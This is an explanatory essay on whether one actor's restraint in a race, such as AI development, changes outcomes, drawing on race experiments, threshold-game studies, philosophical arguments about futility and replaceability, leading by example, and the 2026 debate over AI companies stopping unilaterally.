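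Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting for confirmation is more attractive than keeping to the agreement, and both race to disaster. If news is faster still, a firm can stop first, because a rational rival will soon see it and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm when trust is low. This is probably a reason to aim for quick and reliable monitoring rather than to prefer ignorance, because the harmful range disappears once trust is a little higher. In this example, that happens when each firm thinks there is about a 12% chance that its rival is rational.

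### What people did in a race experiment

In these models, developers calculate their best replies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved when they were paired online and each asked to run a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Each earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

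From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

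The table shows what a player could expect to earn from choosing the same action throughout, using Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If players had to commit to one action for the whole race, the 10% game would be a deadlock, because Unsafe is dominant and both players do slightly better when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. The other two games would be stag hunts. In the experiment, however, players could see each other's moves and respond. A player could therefore choose Unsafe once against somebody who always chooses Safe, stay half a step ahead, and win with very little risk.

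Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. They registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Participants played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

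On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and about 70% of its participants were South African, compared with fewer than a quarter in the 60% group. So the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

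The clearest finding from the exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their predictions failed, is that people responded to their opponent's last move. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This resembles the conditional cooperation that economists see in public-goods experiments, and is roughly how a tit-for-tat player would behave. But in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the effect falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057).

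The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. In one regression, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Without each player's first-round choice in the regression, the p-value was 0.113. Even the significant result applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same regression shows that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This experiment doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, but that is a reasonable hypothesis for another experiment.

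People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, though this result is significant in only some of the regressions. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that none of these patterns shows that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people behave as the equilibrium models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which more profitable strategies spread by imitation. The model predicts, with their reference settings, that players choose Unsafe nearly all the time when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, and almost never when it is 90%. Participants chose Unsafe about half the time at all three risk levels. The model fits the data better when players respond less sharply to payoffs and make more random choices.

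The experiment also does not test the case that worries people most about AI, in which one player's carelessness causes a disaster for both. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The stakes were just a few pounds, and each race lasted minutes. A company might be less willing than these players were to retaliate with carelessness of its own if that could destroy both companies.

### Language models in the same game

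Researchers increasingly use language models as cheap stand-ins for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the two-player race and compared their moves with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

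GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54%, was very close to the human average. But an average gives little information about how a player responds, and most of the models played much more uniformly than people. The races were sorted into eleven common patterns of play. Human participants produced all eleven, while just three accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's races. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

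The models also differed in what their choices depended on. The opponent's last move was by far the best single predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, it predicted almost nothing, and the gap between the players mattered most. A trigger strategy would do little to restrain a rival like GPT-5-nano, because the rival would hardly react to what anyone did.

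It isn't clear that the models understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed in some tests when the researchers relabeled "Safe" and "Unsafe" as P and Q. The stronger models may well do better on such checks, but the paper doesn't report whether they do.

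The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Describing a company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk made almost no difference to their choices. Since an experimenter could get nearly any amount of restraint from some of these models by rewriting a sentence, simulated races of this kind are weak evidence about how human developers would respond to a rival that slows down.

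## Whether one actor's choice changes the outcome

A company is more likely to think its own choice makes no difference when it has nine rivals than when it has one. Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to adopt a safety test that costs 4. If at least seven adopt it, the test becomes standard practice and prevents accidents that would damage the whole industry. This is worth 10 to every company, including those that didn't adopt the test. If fewer than seven adopt it, nothing changes and the adopters have wasted their money.

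Economists call this a *threshold public good*. Each filter on the lake made the water a little cleaner, but here a contribution either changes nothing or decides the result. A contribution is *pivotal* if the group would have missed the result without it, so a company is pivotal only if exactly six of the other nine adopt the test. In that case it pays 4 and gains 10, so even a selfish company should adopt. If five or fewer of the others adopt, it pays 4 and gains nothing. If seven or more adopt, it can get the 10 without paying.

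So neither choice is dominant. The outcome is an equilibrium if no company adopts the test or if exactly seven do. When seven adopt it, each of them gets 6 and each of the other three gets 10, so every company would prefer to be one of the three.

Companies that decide at the same time can only estimate their chance of being pivotal. Suppose each of the other nine adopts the test with probability 0.6, independently of the rest. There are 84 ways to choose six companies out of nine, so the chance that exactly six adopt is 84 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4³, or about 0.25. The company's expected benefit from adopting is 2.5, less than the cost of 4, but the expected benefit to all ten companies combined is 25.

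| Chance that each other company adopts | Chance of being pivotal | Expected gain to the company | Expected gain to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0028 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.074 | 0.74 | 7.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 0.0077 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

If the others each adopt with probability 0.2, even the expected gain to all ten companies is far below the cost of adopting. The same is true at 0.95, because the group will almost certainly succeed anyway. The group's expected gain exceeds the cost when the probability is between about 0.35 and 0.9. The company's own expected gain never covers the cost in this model, because its chance of being pivotal would have to reach 0.4 and never rises above 0.27.

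These totals leave out everyone outside the industry. If fewer accidents were also worth 10,000 to the public, a company with only a 0.0028 chance of being pivotal would add an expected 28 to the total at a cost of 4. A very small chance of being pivotal therefore supports the futility reading only when the stakes aren't large enough to offset it.

### Experiments with thresholds

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) studied how people behave when their group must reach a target or risk losing everything. Each member of a group of six received €40 and gave €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, members kept whatever they had not given, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money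 with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

A member who gives an equal share pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each member can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target therefore makes the members richer only when the risk is 90%. At that risk, a selfish member who knew that her money would decide whether the group reached the target should be willing to give up to €36, but only up to €4 when the risk is 10%.

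Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of the ten facing 50% and none of those facing 10%. The other five groups at 90% failed even though every member had a strong private interest in success. Members could see what others had given but couldn't talk or make promises.

Communication may have made a large difference in a later experiment. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each student could announce a target for the group and a pledge, neither of them binding, and could then buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but every member lost €15 if the group bought too few.

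When a group needed exactly 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine students had bought 135, the tenth could avoid losing €15 by spending €6. Eight of the ten groups with this target succeeded. In each of the two that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than she had pledged, which was enough to make the group miss the target. Another ten groups knew the target but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them succeeded.

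In other groups, a computerised wheel chose the target after the students had bought their chips, and every number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. The chip also paid each of them €0.05. Uncertainty turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and brought her €0.20, while the whole group gained €2.

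All 20 groups with an uncertain target suffered the loss. It was €15 per student in ten of the groups and somewhere between €10 and €20 in the other ten. Sixteen groups had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. The students had pledged nearly 16 chips each on average but bought about 8. The failures came from not knowing the target, as uncertainty about the size of the loss did no measurable harm.

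A student who refused to buy expensive chips was right that they wouldn't repay her, but whether they would help the group depended on how many the others had bought. If the group already had 120 chips, another one was worth twice its price to the group. But with 77 chips, which was about average, one more couldn't lower the risk, and even ten more would have left the group short of 100. The first students to hold back could therefore have done some good by cooperating, but once enough had held back, one more student's cooperation was futile.

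A little uncertainty need not have this effect. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predict that behaviour should change dramatically when uncertainty passes a certain level. With the payoffs of their earlier experiment, an expensive chip repays its buyer if the range of possible targets is less than about 16 chips wide, because each chip then removes a larger share of the risk. In their new experiment, groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow enough and almost always suffered it when the range was wider.

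*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports experiments in which people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty reduced cooperation most when players also didn't know the odds of each possible threshold. AI developers are probably in that position, since nobody can give reliable odds for how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms could pace themselves partly because they knew exactly where the safety threshold was.

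### Effects too small to notice

In much larger groups, a member may not see any effect of its own choice. The argument that cooperation is futile in such groups has two premises. The first is that a single act makes no difference to the outcome. The second is that the importance of an outcome gives nobody a reason to perform an act that makes no difference to it. Most philosophers who reject the argument reject the first premise, because they think people overlook small effects and small chances of having an effect.

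In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover argued against ignoring small effects. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice must count as a fraction of a noticeable one, so a bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred people does as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch.

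Derek Parfit developed the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop. None of the men will feel the difference, but if everyone keeps their water for that reason, the men will get nothing. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) also uses this example.

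Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore small chances when they affect many people or when people take them many times. An engineer might dismiss a one-in-a-million chance that a component of a nuclear reactor will fail disastrously on a given day. With a thousand such components in each of a hundred reactors, a disaster would happen about every ten days.

Giving each participant an equal share of the result does not avoid these puzzles. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why with an example of a kind that Parfit used. Five people together save 25 lives, but four of them would have been enough. With equal shares, the fifth person gets credit for saving five lives, even though all 25 people would have survived without her and she should have gone to save somebody else.

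Kagan also doubts that an unnoticeable change in pain can matter. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel. If no switch changes how the victim feels, no switch seems to do any harm, though a thousand of them cause agony. Kagan argues that such a machine is impossible. If we ask the victim after each switch whether he is in pain, he will say no at the start and yes at the end, so at least one switch must change his answer by making a difference he can perceive.

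This isn't conclusive, because "pain" has no sharp boundary. The victim might change his answer between two states that feel the same to him, just as someone shown a long row of gradually changing colours has to stop saying "red" somewhere. Still, it is hard to see how a thousand changes could add up to agony if none of them mattered even slightly.

### Whether a small chance is large enough

Kagan thinks many cases that seem to involve unnoticeable effects really involve thresholds. His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. It is the same for a crate of any size T, because the chance is 1/T and the effect is T chickens.

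Whether a customer's purchase changes the butcher's order depends on how many customers there are in total, not on who buys the 25th chicken. If the shop sells exactly 50 in a day, all 50 customers made a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any of them had stayed at home. If it sells 67, none of them did, not even the person who bought the 50th, because the next customer would have bought the 50th without her. Kagan accepts that if someone knew for certain that there would be exactly 66 other customers, her own purchase would not harm any chicken.

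Mark Budolfson argues that people usually know something about the total, and that this can invalidate the calculation of one person's expected effect. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (2018) describes a seller, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. One sale could in principle cause him to print 5,000 more shirts, but the chance is far below 1 in 5,000, because sales never come near 18,000. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore almost zero.

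Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack. Supermarkets throw some meat away or sell it for dog food, so they can absorb a small change in sales without changing their orders. Ranchers base the size of their herds mostly on how much land and feed they have, and a one-cent change in the price of beef hardly affects them. The chance that one purchase will change production may therefore be much smaller than Kagan's argument requires.

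A larger version of the safety-test example helps explain the disagreement. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, 700 must adopt the test, and success is again worth 10 to each, or 10,000 in total. A company that considers every number of other adopters equally likely has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being pivotal, so its expected contribution to the total is 10, as in Kagan's kind of case. If the company instead knows that each of the others will adopt independently with probability 0.6, it can expect about 600 adopters, with very little variation. Its chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 75 billion, and its expected contribution is practically zero, as in Budolfson's example.

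But few actors know this much. A company that knows only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8 has about a 1 in 300 chance of being pivotal, and its expected contribution is 33. Slack makes an act futile only if the actor can be confident that the process is far from any threshold.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, use this kind of uncertainty against Budolfson. They start from an economic estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would produce about 760,000 more. The expected effects of the million purchases must add up to that number, so they can't all be close to zero. Some purchases may have much less effect than others, such as those at a shop that has just filled its freezers. But a typical buyer has no reason to think hers is one of these, so she should expect an effect not far below 0.76 of a chicken.

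Isaacs and colleagues concede that Kagan's conclusion doesn't follow from the mere existence of thresholds. In Budolfson's T-shirt business, Richard would print the same number of shirts even if he sold a thousand more. Their argument therefore also needs the evidence that large changes in chicken buying do change production, despite the slack. Even for an imaginary restaurant chain whose monthly order has stayed the same for ten years, they calculate that each extra chicken's worth of sandwiches would add more than 0.08 of a chicken to production.

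Budolfson seems right that the difference one act makes can't be worked out from mathematics alone, but Isaacs and colleagues have the better case about chickens. Their method suggests a test for other cases. If a moderately large group of actors would change the outcome by cooperating, and one of them can't tell where the slack is, that actor should expect its own effect to be near the group's average. This test is harder to apply to AI because there are few past withdrawals of researchers or companies from which to estimate the effect of a large change.

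### Helping without being pivotal

Julia Nefsky rejects the second premise of the futility argument. In a philosophy blog post, *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it won't make a difference. On her view, an act makes progress towards an outcome if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to occur because too few people perform acts of that kind. Someone who adds a pint to the cart helps as long as it might still arrive in the desert with too little water, but another pint is superfluous once there is certain to be enough.

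Not every contribution helps in this sense. In one of Nefsky's later examples, a vending machine sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. If someone puts in ten dollars and presses the button, two bars come out. The last two dollars are in the machine too, but they bought nothing.

Nefsky's account fits the way people often explain why they take part in something large. A volunteer who searches one field for a missing child doesn't have to believe that the search would fail without her. But the account is less helpful when cooperating requires a sacrifice. If the men in the desert will certainly feel the same whether or not I add my pint, it isn't obvious why I should give it to them instead of to a thirsty neighbour who would feel better at once. *What Is the Point of Helping?* challenges Nefsky's solution. An actor weighing its sacrifice against the good it might do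 needs to know how strong its reason to help is, which it can judge more clearly from expected effects.

The practical disagreement may be small. If too few pints could still leave the men thirsty, there is usually some chance that one pint more or less would change how somebody feels, so Kagan can also recognise a reason to contribute. The two accounts differ in practice only if the actor is certain that its act won't change anything that matters.

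### When somebody else would do the work

The buyer of the 50th chicken made no difference because another customer would have taken her place. People use the same argument to defend working on a dangerous technology, saying that somebody else would do it anyway. The strength of this defence depends on how much of the work others would do and how they would do it.

Suppose an actor does an amount of work W, and others would do a share s of that work if the actor withdrew. Its withdrawal then reduces the total by W × (1 − s). The total falls by all of W if s is 0, and stays the same if s is 1, which means the actor is fully replaceable. In the chicken market, s is about 0.24, because when some people stop buying, the price falls a little and others buy more.

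If one actor withdraws, others may do the same work more safely or less safely. If the actor withdraws W units of work and others take up a share s of them, harm falls by W × (h − s × k), where h is the harm per unit when the original actor does the work and k is the harm per unit when a substitute does. Withdrawal increases harm when s × k is greater than h.

Suppose an engineer's work brings a product's release forward by ten days each year. She quits, and her employer leaves the post empty for three months before hiring someone 80% as productive. In the first year, the new engineer works for nine months at 80% of her speed, so s is 0.6 and the project loses four days. It loses two days in each later year.

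The industry as a whole could lose more than her old employer does. If her replacement came from a rival, the rival has to hire somebody too, and the chain continues until a firm hires someone from outside the industry. If that last person is half as productive as the engineer who quit, the industry loses five days' progress a year, while her old employer loses only two. But if she goes to work for a competitor herself, the industry may lose nothing. If she takes a job in safety research, the effect of her choice also includes her work there, minus what the next-best applicant would have done.

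Her character also matters. Suppose she often persuades colleagues to run extra tests, and her replacement doesn't. If her work does a harm of 1 per unit and her replacement's does 2, her ten units did a harm of 10, while the replacement's eight do 16. By leaving, she has slowed the product but made it more dangerous. This is a common argument for staying, and sometimes a good one, but people easily overestimate how much they restrain their colleagues, especially when they are well paid to stay.

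An employer that can replace one engineer may not be able to replace a hundred. Suppose it can find only three suitable applicants. If three engineers quit, it replaces them all, and the number of people working stays the same. If four quit, one post stays empty, and any of the four could have prevented this by staying. So an engineer who doesn't know how many colleagues are about to quit can't conclude that her own resignation would be futile just because her employer could replace her today.

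The same formula applies to a firm that leaves a market. Suppose it sells 100 units a year. After it leaves, rivals pick up 70 of those sales and the other 30 no longer happen, so s is 0.7. If every unit does a harm of 1, whoever makes it, the exit prevents a harm of 30. If the rivals' products are twice as harmful, those 70 sales do a harm of 140, and the exit increases total harm by 40. Total harm stays the same if the rivals' products are about 1.4 times as harmful as the firm's own.

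A large firm is often harder to replace than an engineer, at least at first, because its rivals may lack the factories or computing power to serve all its customers. They can build these within a few years, and the extra customers give them a reason to. So s may be 0.3 in the year after the firm leaves and 0.9 five years later.

### Prevention, delay and a change of hands

If s rises towards 1 over time, withdrawal has delayed the work more than prevented it. The delay can still be valuable, just as saving a patient's life is valuable even though it only delays death. A delay can also give people time to do something that lasts, as when the scientists at Asilomar used a seven-month pause to agree on precautions.

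Suppose laboratory A will finish a new technology in 2040, with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and laboratory B will finish it in 2041. If A stops, the technology arrives a year later. If safety research reduces the risk by one percentage point a year and B is as careful as A, the risk is then 9%. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, A prevents 10 units of expected harm by stopping, from which we must subtract what people lose by waiting a year for the benefits.

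Now suppose B is less careful, so the risk in 2041 is 14%. A's withdrawal still delays the technology by a year, but it raises the expected harm from 100 to 140. The extra year of research reduces the harm a little, but having B build the technology instead of A increases it much more. A's withdrawal doesn't prevent the technology, but it does change the outcome, because it determines which laboratory builds the technology and how dangerous it is.

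In 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. The programme continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Google's employees changed who did the work but didn't stop it, and it is hard to say whether they delayed it. Whether the change was for the better depends on how Google's work would have compared with that of its successors.

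An actor's position in a race limits how much delay it can cause directly by stopping. If the leader is two months ahead of the next company and the others continue as before, it can delay the technology by at most two months. Under the same condition, a company in third place can't delay it at all, although it can still keep its own product from doing harm. Stopping could have a larger effect if the others respond. For example, the two leaders might test for longer if they had been cutting their testing short for fear of the third company.

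## Whether restraint by one actor leads others to follow

A company that stops can change the outcome by influencing its rivals. They might slow down because they have learned something from it about the danger, or because they are less afraid of falling behind. A company that spends three extra months on testing and stays in business also makes it harder for others to claim that they can't afford to do the same. If the public hears about the company's restraint, voters and politicians may put pressure on the whole industry. But rivals may instead take the customers the cautious company gives up, and the least careful of them may end up in the lead.

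### How likely the others must be to follow

Suppose a company thinks that if it pauses, its rivals will slow down with probability q. It gains G if they do and loses L if they don't. Its expected gain from pausing is q × G − (1 − q) × L, which is positive if q is greater than L/(G + L). If G is 60 and L is 20, the pause is worth the risk when q is above 25%.

G and L can measure private payoffs or impartial value, and the choice may change whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose the company would gain 10 if others followed and lose 30 if they didn't, while everyone affected, counted together, would gain 900 or lose 100. The company comes out ahead on average only if the chance that others follow is above 75%, but for society the threshold is 10%. Between those figures, a pause is expected to hurt the company and benefit society. If a reckless rival would take the lead, society's loss might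 be 900 instead of 100, which would raise its threshold to 50%.

The formula counts only rivals that slow down because of the pause, not any that would have slowed down anyway. In the stag hunt, one of the four race games, neither developer could see the other's choice, and going slow was better only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose instead that the rival will see the first developer's choice, and has a 10% chance of going slow if the first developer races. Racing is then worth −5 to the first developer, and going slow is worth more if it raises the rival's chance of going slow to just over 31%. In the prisoner's dilemma, another of the four games, going slow would have to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points.

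One developer's restraint is less likely to lead a rival to follow in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. In either game, a rival that sees the first developer go slow gets 50 if it does the same. If it races instead, it gets 40 in the stag hunt but 80 in the prisoner's dilemma. So in a single round of the stag hunt, visible restraint by the first developer is enough to bring about joint restraint, provided both developers see the same payoffs. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the rival will race anyway unless it cares about more than its own payoff.

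### Followers and leaders in experiments

Many people in laboratory experiments seem to care about more than their own payoff. In "Are People Conditionally Cooperative?" (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put in the group account paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so a selfish player would give none. Each student filled in a table showing how many tokens they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so the answers could cost money.

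Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing no matter how much the others gave, and 14% gave more as the others' giving rose to a certain point, then less as it rose further. Most of the conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the average they were responding to, so cooperation would tend to shrink if people kept responding to one another.

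Suppose one member of such a group gives all 20 tokens first. On average, half of the three followers then give 90% as much, or 18 tokens each, and the rest give nothing, so the followers give 27 in total. The leader gets back 0.4 × (20 + 27), or 18.8, so she loses 1.2, while the group as a whole gains 28.2. Her loss is small because her example brings in more tokens than she gave. If only one follower in six responded on average, she would lose 8.4.

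Some of this apparent reciprocity may come from confusion. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West found in 2016 that many people fill in the table much the same way when they know the other players are computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity.

In experiments on leading by example, one member usually contributes first while the others watch. Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden (2003) used a game that resembles pollution, in which players could invest in something that paid them but harmed the whole group. Followers invested less in it when a leader set a good example, though the effect was small. Werner Güth and colleagues (2007) found that leaders raised contributions to a public good, and raised them much further when they could exclude a member from the group, a power that a company that pauses does not have over its rivals.

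A leader's influence may also fade. In "Leaders as Role Models and 'Belief Managers' in Social Dilemmas" (2018), Gächter and Elke Renner report that leaders strongly influenced what followers expected and gave at the start. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to other followers' past contributions than to the leader's current one. A generous leader could do little to rescue a group that had begun badly.

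Leading by example can work even among selfish players if the leader knows something the others don't. Suppose two laboratories can each spend 4 on a new safety method. Each laboratory that adopts it brings a benefit of 0, 3 or 6 to itself and the same to the other. The three values are equally likely, and only the first laboratory knows which is correct. The second would not adopt the method on its own, because it expects a benefit of 3 for a cost of 4. But if it sees the first laboratory adopt the method, it can infer that the benefit is 3 or 6, so it expects 4.5 and adopts the method too.

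The first laboratory can foresee how the second will respond. If the benefit is 3, the first would lose 1 by adopting the method alone but gains 2 if the second follows, so it leads. If both knew that the benefit was 3, the second would free ride and the first would have no reason to start. Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested a game of this kind in 2007. Leading by example raised contributions when only the leader knew the return, but had no effect on total contributions when both players knew it.

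By this reasoning, an AI company's pause should influence rivals most when the company is responding to something alarming it has seen in its own unreleased models. The pause also has to be expensive, because otherwise a company that had seen nothing alarming could pause for the publicity. If the danger is already widely known, the pause adds little information, though it may still reduce rivals' fear of being overtaken.

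### Small steps between hostile states

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to take the first step, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of conciliatory acts in advance and carries them out on schedule. Each act is small enough to leave that side's defences intact. It invites the other side to respond in some way of its own, and keeps going for a while even if it gets no answer. It takes larger steps only if the other side reciprocates.

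Unlike tit for tat, GRIT is meant for opponents who are already defecting and would each see a single friendly act as a trick. Svenn Lindskold and colleagues later tested it in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas and generally found that people cooperated more with a partner who announced cooperative moves and then made them.

The usual historical example is from 1963. On 10 June, President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. On 5 August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this period "the Kennedy experiment" and saw in it a series of reciprocated moves like those Osgood wanted.

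Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963 may have made the Partial Test Ban Treaty easier to reach, but we can't tell whether the talks would have failed without it. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments eight months earlier, and Kennedy announced in the same speech as the suspension that the two countries and Britain had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. Both superpowers had also completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so they gave up little by stopping, and both went on testing underground.

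Mikhail Gorbachev tried something similar with less success. The Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join it. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union extended its pause several times before resuming tests in February 1987. The pause did lead Soviet officials to let American scientists install earthquake sensors near their main test site in 1986, which showed that foreign monitoring was possible.

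### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In "Against SURA", published in autumn 2026, Scott Alexander argued that the most careful AI developers should not stop while others race. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He says its supporters demand that companies worried about AI stop no matter what their rivals do, that worried employees quit no matter what their role is, and that worried countries restrict AI no matter what other countries do.

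Alexander supports a coordinated pause. His March 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a monitored pause by America and China, while the other keeps objecting to a pause by America alone. In *Open Thread 424*, on the same blog, he called it reasonable to ask companies to promise to pause if every other company did, though he thought this very unlikely to happen.

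In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises how the alternatives to a global pause would work. The pause is called Plan A, and the alternatives are grouped as Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned about *alignment*, which means making AI act in line with human values, first build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and use the lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

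The plan requires the careful companies to stay ahead, so stopping now would spoil it. Alexander's argument therefore assumes that less careful rivals would keep racing. It also assumes that alignment is feasible even under pressure. He puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90% of the time. His third premise concerns the public. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA would make even a global pause less likely.

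Zvi rejects the third premise and doubts the second. He thinks that people who quit and sound the alarm obviously help raise awareness, and that even a fairly good attempt at alignment during a race could fail for several reasons, including poor work inside the companies. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may never come and much of humanity's chance may then depend on Plan C. But he still expects a little more SURA to benefit both plans, although Plan C would suffer if every careful person left the industry.

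That distinction matters because the gain from publicity and the loss of careful staff probably don't grow at the same rate. The first prominent resignation may attract a lot of attention and take very little expertise from a company, while the hundredth may attract almost no attention and leave a safety team short of people.

The disagreement about alignment also changes how likely others must be to follow. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities of a good outcome.

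| View of alignment | Careful leader keeps racing | It stops and nobody follows | It stops and all follow | Chance of following needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 75% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 20% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Somebody who thinks careful racing will probably end badly can reasonably stop with much less confidence that others will follow than somebody who thinks it will probably end well. The more optimistic person has more to lose by giving up the lead and less to gain from a pause. So two people could agree completely about how rivals would behave and still disagree about stopping.

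Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the second premise in an exchange with Alexander that Zvi reproduces. He thought it was wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Even that lead may be optimistic, since CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to use.

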